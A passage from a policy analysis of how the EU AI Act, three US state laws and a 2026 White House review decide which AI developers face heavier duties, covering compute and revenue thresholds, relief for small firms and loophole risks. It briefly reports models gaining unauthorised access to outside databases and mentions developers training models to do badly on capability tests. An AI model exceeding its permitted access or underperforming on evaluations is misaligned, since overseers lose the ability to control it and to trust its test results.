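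A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. Erben and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning expected a rule of this kind to cover only 14 to 16 models a year. The threshold would also protect entrants automatically, because it would rise whenever the leaders scaled up. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which the leaders prefer to keep secret, and a small developer could not be sure of its tier until another developer had finished training.

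### Is compute the right measure?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in May 2024. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model. The amount also rises with the developer's budget, so a threshold leaves out most small companies. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

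Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued in July 2024 that compute thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Small new models were beating much larger old ones, and developers could make a model more capable without much more training compute, by using better data or letting it work longer on each question. Cohere made the same case in a policy paper. Hooker wanted thresholds that change as the field develops and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

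Hooker's argument soon got strong support. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more compute on each question. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, whose published test scores were close to those of the leading American models. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of one) of training data. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

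6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or a third of the EU threshold. The presumption would have missed a model that rivalled some of the best in the world, though the Commission could have designated it.

Heim has since moved somewhat towards the critics. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which he wrote with three others, accepts that the link between compute and capability has weakened. It notes, for example, that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after initial training, whereas developers had usually spent nearly all of it on initial training. The paper still considers compute the best measure available before a model's release. But its relative threshold resembles what Hooker asked for, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether compute alone should trigger the presumption. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) sees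 the reliance on single numbers as a significant departure from the technological neutrality of the Act's original design.

The EU uses compute for more than Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024. Crossing the 10^25 threshold triggers all the heavier duties at once, including the duty to reduce risks, rather than just closer scrutiny. The right to contest the presumption makes the threshold more like a filter, but only if the Commission decides such cases quickly and accepts evidence that a small company can afford to produce.

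### A power of revision that the Commission has not used

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes under a power the legislature has given it. It enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period either can extend by three more. By comparison, an amendment to the seabed treaty needs 129 ratifications.

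The Commission's power to revise the threshold has a mild sunset clause. It runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this. Inaction therefore leaves the power in place, whereas the American drug regulator loses its authority to collect fees if Congress does nothing. The Act sets no timetable for reviewing the threshold and lets the Commission decide when a revision is "necessary". Erben and colleagues recommend a twice-yearly review of how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how far algorithms have improved.

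The technical preparation is well advanced. Between September 2024 and June 2025, outside experts coordinated by the Joint Research Centre wrote six studies on subjects such as measuring compute and telling a new model from a modified one (European Commission, 2025). In July 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal Commission note put the review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and it had not changed by early December.

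The Commission may have good reasons for waiting. Its enforcement powers began only in August, and raising the threshold then would have released some developers from the heavier tier just as it gained the means to inspect them. But the delay makes planning harder for entrants. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for 2027 has to budget for the heavier tier without knowing whether it will still be in that tier at release. A large company, which is far above any likely threshold, can plan with more certainty.

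### Relief for small companies

The Act's relief for small companies mostly concerns its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems are used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and education, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and follow written procedures for design, testing and monitoring (a "quality management system"). They must also assess whether a system complies before selling it.

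The EU amended these rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

The Omnibus extended some of the relief from small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps. In the AI Act, these are companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. In the EU's 2026 privacy package, the same term covers companies with up to 999 employees, so a firm with 900 would be a small mid-cap under that package but a large company under the AI Act.

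| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| Quality management in proportion to size (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | Yes, since 2026, if independent; previously only firms with fewer than ten staff | No |
| Priority access to national sandboxes (Article 62) | Yes | No |
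| Priority access to an EU-level sandbox (Article 57) | Yes, since 2026 | Yes, since 2026 |
| Lower fees for outside assessment (Article 62) | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fines (Article 99) | Yes | Yes, since 2026, except for banned practices |

The documentation form may prove the most useful of these measures, because the outside bodies that assess some systems must accept it. The Commission still has to write the form, and firms that want to simplify their documentation must use it. The fee reduction matters less because only some systems, mainly those for biometrics or in regulated products, need an outside assessor. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems, for example, assess their own products.

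A sandbox is a programme in which a company tests its system under an authority's supervision before selling it. SMEs get priority access to national sandboxes and can normally use them for free. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open them, a year longer than before, so some countries may not have one yet.

Article 63's independence condition is stricter than the FDA's affiliate rule because it excludes any SME with a "partner" or "linked" enterprise, however few people the two employ together. Under the EU's definition, a corporate investor with a 25% stake is normally a partner, but a venture capital fund with a minority stake is not. Even a very small start-up could therefore lose the relief by taking money from an industrial company.

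In another way, the SME definition (which the European Medicines Agency also uses) is too generous, because a company has to meet only one of its two financial limits. A developer with 200 staff, €1 billion in the bank and no sales therefore qualifies for help meant for companies that cannot afford lawyers.

The Omnibus reduces the jump in the maximum fine when a company outgrows the SME category. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs it is whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum was €1.5 million as an SME and rose tenfold to €15 million once it outgrew the category. Under the Omnibus, the maximum now rises gradually with turnover to €4.5 million at €150 million, then increases a little over threefold to €15 million.

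Developers of general-purpose models get much less relief. Article 101 caps their fines at the higher of 3% of annual turnover and €15 million, whatever the company's size. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in principle be fined €15 million, three times its yearly sales, for a breach involving its model, but at most €150,000 for most breaches involving a high-risk system. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose one that large, but investors may still worry.

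These developers get some help through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply. The Act requires the Code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in providers' size and capacity, and small and mid-sized signatories may be exempt from some of them. They can also ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, for help with outside evaluation.

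Other commitments are harder to scale down. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, which requires a provider to assign people to oversee risk, own it, support and monitor the work, and assure that it was done properly. Google can set up a department for each task, but a company of 30 people still needs someone to check the work who did not do it, and may have nobody to spare.

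### What the Omnibus left alone

The Omnibus did not change the tiers for general-purpose models or their threshold, and the National Law Review notes that it did not delay the duties on these models either. Its largest change to the high-risk rules was to postpone them. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mainly gained time. ACT, a trade association, had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. Its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) is more favourable than Raposo, finding that the Omnibus helps with several of ACT's concerns but leaves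 gaps.

If a start-up's investors discount the future at 20% a year, postponing a one-off cost by 16 months reduces its present value by about a fifth. But the later date also gives companies longer to qualify for a grandfather clause. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore sell it without complying, while a rival that launches a similar one in January 2028 must comply from the first sale.

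The advantage will not last long for software that changes every few months, but it could last for years for a medical device or an industrial machine whose design rarely changes. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have a similar but shorter advantage, with until August 2027 to comply.

### The disputed cost of a high-risk system

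*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add 17% to development costs. Both figures go back to a study that researchers at the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission in 2021, three years before the Act became law.

The 17% comes from an example system that costs €170,000 to develop. The researchers estimated that a company not already meeting any of the Act's requirements, such as those for data, documentation and human oversight, would spend about €29,000 to meet them. They estimated quality management separately, at €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The upper figure and one year's maintenance add up to roughly €400,000.

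The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used these numbers in July 2021 to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million and a high-risk system could lose 40% of its profit, which implies a profit margin of 10%. People involved in the original study objected that the prediction applied the 17% to all AI spending, when they expected only a small share of systems to be high-risk. They also pointed out that many companies already have a quality management system and would only have to extend it.

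The objection refutes the €31 billion estimate, but it applies less to start-ups. Established companies, such as makers of medical devices, are the most likely to have quality management already. The €400,000 figure was calculated for a new company with one product, which cannot spread that sum over other products as a firm with ten systems could. The relief in Articles 17 and 63 at least targets quality management, which is by far the largest fixed cost in the estimate. How much it saves will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write. Nobody can compare the estimates with full spending under the rules before December 2027, when the first of these duties begin.

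### Staying within the letter of the law

High costs give companies a reason to try to get around the Act. Yew and colleagues describe what lawyers call "avoision", conduct that obeys a law's wording but defeats its purpose. Some companies may try to leave the Act's scope altogether, for example by adding a human who nominally approves each decision and then arguing that the system is not autonomous. As a precedent, they cite seed producers who used radiation and chemicals, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, to create similar plants that the rules did not cover.

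Other companies may use the Act's exemptions for research and open-source models while withholding important details. Or they may accept that the Act applies but try to qualify for a category with lighter duties. Chrysler did this with a car it designed in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. The company imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats. Yew and colleagues had little evidence of such conduct under the AI Act because it was still too new. Their taxonomy therefore lists plausible risks without measuring how common they are.

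For general-purpose models, the obvious way to stay below the threshold is to reduce the compute that counts towards it. A developer might train a large model for internal use, generate training data with it for a smaller one, and declare only the compute used to train the smaller model. The Act's preamble addresses this by counting the compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as initial training. But developers keep inventing new methods, and Erben and colleagues warn that each definition creates an incentive to design models around it.

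They propose requiring two calculations of a developer's compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The other uses the model's size and the amount of training data, as in the DeepSeek calculation above. A large gap between the results, or a model that performs suspiciously well for its declared compute, would justify an investigation. Cloud companies could confirm the figures from their own records, but it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand those records.

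The leading developers gain little from such tricks because they are too far above 10^25 for anyone to believe they were below it. Developers that are catching up are much closer to the threshold and have more to gain. The Commission currently relies heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a group of civil society organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify compute and test results.

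The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. If most of the AI Office's staff are busy with the largest companies, a small developer that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP may never have to prove it, and an honest competitor that declares 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will bear costs that the small developer avoids.

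## California, New York and Illinois: duties set by compute and revenue

The EU's heavier tier can include a start-up that has trained one large model and sold nothing. California, New York and Illinois have tried to spare such companies by setting the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 FLOP, and reserving most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two follow in January 2027.

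None of the three laws requires a licence. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not operate there without filing a statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Neither statute lets the regulator refuse a developer that has done both, so the requirement is a form of registration.

### SB 1047: compute and training cost

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill had two main parts. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have required them by law to take reasonable care to avoid those harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for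 damages.

The bill at first defined these models by compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Critics objected that as computing got cheaper, the bill would cover far more than the leading models. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, that the computing must have cost more than $100 million.

At the chip prices used above for the EU threshold, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so the cost test would have exempted nobody. At half the price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million and be exempt, and a developer would reach $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. As prices fell, the cost test would therefore have raised the compute threshold without a vote or a review.

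Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups such as TechNet wanted amendments.

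### Three laws with the same two tiers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

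| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Basic report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | Same as New York |
| Extra duties of large ones | Published safety framework; risk summaries for each new model; regular reports on risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
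| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Charge for the regulator's costs | None | Shared among large developers | Shared among large developers |

The light tier's duties cost almost nothing for a company that has just spent $140 million on a training run. The basic report gives the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers usually publish this information with a new model anyway. They must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid them to punish safety staff who report dangers.

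The duties on smaller developers are also hard to enforce. All three statutes reserve their civil penalties for large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue that hides an incident breaks the law but cannot be fined under it. In California, employees who report the incident can sue if the company retaliates, but this requires an employee to come forward. Exempting smaller developers from penalties is a poor way to help entrants, because an incident report takes little work to write and is equally useful to the public whatever the size of the company that sends it.

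The main duty in the heavy tier is to write and follow a safety framework. In it, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also describe its safeguards, how it protects unreleased models against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The California legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, so the law required little new work from them. A company that later crosses $500 million in revenue will have to produce a kind of document that the incumbents designed, though it can choose its own safeguards, which a detailed technical standard would not allow.

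Companies that build on someone else's model are mostly outside these laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York does not treat a firm as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on others' models. California counts only the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A start-up that fine-tunes a large model would therefore be covered only if its own compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, whereas in the EU a third of the original model's compute is enough.

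### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed the first version of its law in June 2025, with thresholds based on training cost. It then rewrote the bill to match California's two tiers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no cost test, though some summaries still list one of $100 million. The Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

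A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will divide its costs among large developers "in pro rata shares", but the statute does not specify the basis for those shares. If the office cost $5 million a year and eight developers qualified, equal shares would be $625,000 each, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company that had just reached $600 million. Shares based on revenue would be far smaller for that company. The office can choose the basis by regulation, and revenue would be better for entrants. Illinois does not specify the basis either.

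Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It made Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor from January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 counts as large from 1 January 2029 and needs an auditor by April. By comparison, companies newly listed on the American stock market get up to five years before their first similar audit.

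The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties and has adequate internal controls, but not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass. The limited scope also keeps the audit fairly cheap for an entrant, since most of the work is reading documents and interviewing staff.

### Revenue, compute or research spending

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued for a revenue threshold before California adopted one. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, reject training cost as a threshold because nobody can calculate it consistently. Their best example is a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from its own larger model. They estimate that the small model cost less than $1,000 if the law counts only the last stage of training,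 millions if it also counts the research behind those answers, and close to $1 billion if it counts all the related research at both companies.

They reject compute thresholds because these go out of date. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters, and two years later most commercial models were larger than that. They argue that revenue shows a company has succeeded in the market and can pay for lawyers and auditors.

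Some suggested revenue thresholds would protect far more than start-ups. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing the $550 billion cutoff from a bill on competition in online markets, and also mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so a revenue test set at $550 billion would have exempted even Google. A $100 billion test would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic.

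a16z invests in start-ups, so it gains from rules that exempt them. It was among the first backers of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under a revenue test, such a company faces only the lighter duties while it has no product to sell. The argument about measuring costs is sound despite a16z's interest, but Appenzeller and Perault do not discuss whether a small developer's model could be dangerous.

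Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan also want to regulate the company, but based on its spending. Their paper's sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House's science office.

They object to compute thresholds partly because it is unclear whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and failed training runs, neither of which SB 53 mentions explicitly. They also point out that small models can be very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and a hundred copies working together may be more dangerous than one big model. Other risks do not come from any particular model. For example, a company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety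 systems.

SB 53 resembles a compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought could be a "sensible, intermediate step", in which a model's compute helps decide which companies are covered but the duties extend to a company's general conduct. The California Report likewise recommended combining compute, which it considered the most attractive measure of cost, with other measures. It expressed caution about relying on general features of the developer, such as its size.

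The choice between revenue and research spending matters most for a rich company with few sales. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research can easily afford to comply, and it may be building models as dangerous as Google's. With few sales, it would fall in the heavy tier only if the threshold were based on research spending. Revenue's main advantage is that it is easier to check, since companies can argue for years over what counts as research. A law could cover developers that exceed either threshold, which would exempt small start-ups but not the richest ones.

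Like the FDA's fee waiver, the state laws treat companies under common control as one. A start-up that Google controls therefore counts as large from its first day, but one in which Google holds a small minority stake normally does not.

### The small developer with a dangerous model

Newsom raised the main safety objection to all these size tests in his message vetoing SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law about the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. How much a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue, and it depends less each year on the compute used to train the model.

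SB 53 is open to the same objection, since it kept the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Newsom could still sign it without contradicting himself, because a disclosure law that covers the wrong companies does less harm than a liability law with the same fault.

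The objection grows stronger as training a model of a given capability takes less compute. Suppose a model that can seriously help with a biological attack takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, or about $1.4 billion of computing. If the compute needed for the same performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for language models, it will take 10^26 FLOP in a little over two years. After that, a developer could train an equally capable model without having to file even a basic report with any of the three states. DeepSeek's V3, which rivalled some of the best models of 2024, took about a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP to train.

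A common reply is that such developers are rare. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its systems. Dangerous abilities will probably appear at these firms first. If the firms report what they find, governments have perhaps two years to prepare before much smaller developers can build models with the same abilities. This is a good reason to start with the largest companies, but it only gives governments more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to risks from models behind the frontier. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty.

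How strong this reply is depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose the heavy tier costs each developer $10 million a year. The duties pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of an incident that causes $1 billion in damage by one percentage point, which is a lot to expect from rules on a typical small developer. A cut of only 0.01 percentage points is enough if the incident is a pandemic that causes $100 billion in damage. An exemption that makes sense for most harms can therefore be a mistake for biological weapons.

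Another option is to give every developer a light duty. The three laws partly do this by requiring every developer above 10^26 FLOP to report incidents, whatever its revenue. But the basic report on a model does not have to cover dangerous abilities, so a small developer can comply fully by listing the model's languages and intended uses, without mentioning biology. A light duty would be more useful if it required a standard automated test for the most dangerous abilities, which need not be expensive, and applied well below 10^26 FLOP.

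The most direct solution is to let the result of such a test decide the tier. Under a capability trigger, a developer of any size would take on the heavy duties if its model passed a set level of skill in, say, designing pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan see several obstacles. Researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Abilities emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a developer might not know its tier until it had paid for the training. Worst of all, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because they could avoid regulation by not finding any.

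That last problem arises mainly if testing is optional. If every developer above a modest compute threshold has to run the same test, none can avoid duties by not testing, although some may train their models to do badly on it. Entrants would still have to pay for the test and face uncertainty about its result. The state could pay instead, and reduce the uncertainty by letting developers test early versions of a model in confidence. For biological and cyber risks, this seems better than exempting small developers and hoping that their models remain less capable.

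### Who can move the thresholds

California is the only one of the three states that requires a regular review of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the meaning of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature does not have to respond, and any change requires a new law. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation. By then, the compute needed for a given level of performance might have fallen by almost two-thirds.

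SB 1047 would have given officials this power. According to a digest of the bill on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, regulations approved by a new board would have updated the definition of a covered model each year. The EU has the opposite weakness to California's current law, because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law but has no deadline for deciding. A state could combine an annual deadline with the power to change the threshold.

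Under the statute, the department should also aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier. The threshold will therefore tend to rise as leading developers train bigger models, which protects entrants from gradually coming under the law. "Large" should describe "well-resourced frontier developers", which gives the department grounds to recommend counting research spending or funds raised alongside revenue.

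The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, verifiable by outsiders, and usable by developers before training starts. A capability trigger does badly on all three counts. Unless the legislature changes these instructions, the yearly review is therefore unlikely to address dangerous small developers, even though legislators acknowledged the problem in the same law.

New York's office will send legislators a yearly report from January 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency will do the same from January 2029. Both reports must include any changes the agency recommends, but neither law specifically requires them to cover thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a separate bill with the same name as the one that passed, would have required a review of the definitions. If only California changed its threshold,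 a developer could be in the heavy tier in Illinois but not covered by California's law. New York's office can make rules to implement its law and may consider further reporting duties, so it has more freedom than California officials to act without legislators.

### CalCompute

SB 53 also promised some direct help through CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would preferably be at the University of California and would have staff to run it and train its users. One of its purposes is to widen access to computing, which is usually the largest obstacle to training a model. The law set up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, study its cost and propose who could use it.

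The legislature has not funded CalCompute. This part of SB 53 takes effect only once a budget provides money, and SB 1047 had the same condition. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the May budget review left CalCompute out. An independent group then formed a consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The consortium includes researchers from seven Californian universities and plans to publish a report by 1 January 2027 on what public computing already exists and who still needs it.

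On 16 November the agency recommended building CalCompute and funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that review models for safety risks, and a law Newsom signed in September lets the state certify them, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Large companies would probably pay most of the surcharge, since they have the most to verify. But a small developer that chose to have its model reviewed would also pay unless the state exempted it, which would discourage voluntary reviews that could win it customers.

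Even with funding, CalCompute may do little for commercial entrants. Its planners talk mainly about universities, non-profit organisations and community groups, and the agency wants it to give independent researchers enough computing to test advanced models. SB 53 does not specify whether start-ups could use it. A single run at 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million in computing, so a start-up could use a public cluster of ordinary size to fine-tune a model or run safety tests, but not to train a model that rivals the leading ones.

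### The first year under SB 53

The public knows little so far about how developers have complied with California's law. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports in confidence. Its first anonymised summary of them is due in January 2027, as is the attorney general's first summary of reports from employees.

In the best-known dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. Because the law penalises a large developer for breaking its own promises, a vague framework is safer than a strict one. Incumbents with experienced lawyers can write theirs with this in mind, while a company that has just crossed $500 million in revenue may promise more than it can deliver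 if it copies a stricter rival's framework.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law's first year, says the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. It notes that during that year models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such incidents have increased pressure for stricter rules. In December 2026 Californian legislators proposed the Assure Act, which would introduce outside safety auditors and extend the state's rules to more companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

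Data on entrants will improve a little in 2027, when New York and Illinois start publishing the names of large developers that have filed their statements. Anyone will then be able to see when a new company reaches the heavy tier. No state has to list the developers in the light tier, so it will be harder to tell how many small companies train frontier models, or whether any gave up because of the rules.

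## The 2026 White House review of frontier models: approval without published thresholds

None of the three state laws lets officials hold back a model. No federal law requires a licence to release one either, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew one model and OpenAI delayed another after the federal government intervened. The White House has since set up a review for the most capable models but has not said publicly which models the review covers.

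### From the June order to the autumn commitment

The review grew out of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and considered too good at finding software flaws for general release. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government select together. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*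 (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order calls this framework voluntary. It adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with stricter safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. According to Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026), Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it shut off access for everyone.

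OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it gave access only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. It described the limit as temporary and argued that such restrictions should not become standard, according to *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners*. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gives the public release date as 9 July, a few days after Anthropic relaunched Fable 5. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and about three weeks for Fable's return.

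Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. On 4 August, the White House briefed leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain the text and the legal reasoning behind it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

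On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, submit to independent audits, and have a board-level committee review reports on their controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). By early December, Congress had passed no law to replace these arrangements.

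### Is it a licence?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He says the government now sets the standard, helps choose who gets early access, and decides when the public may use the model. He sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to any developer that declines to take part. Critics on the right use similar language, including Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who called the system a "de facto licensing regime".

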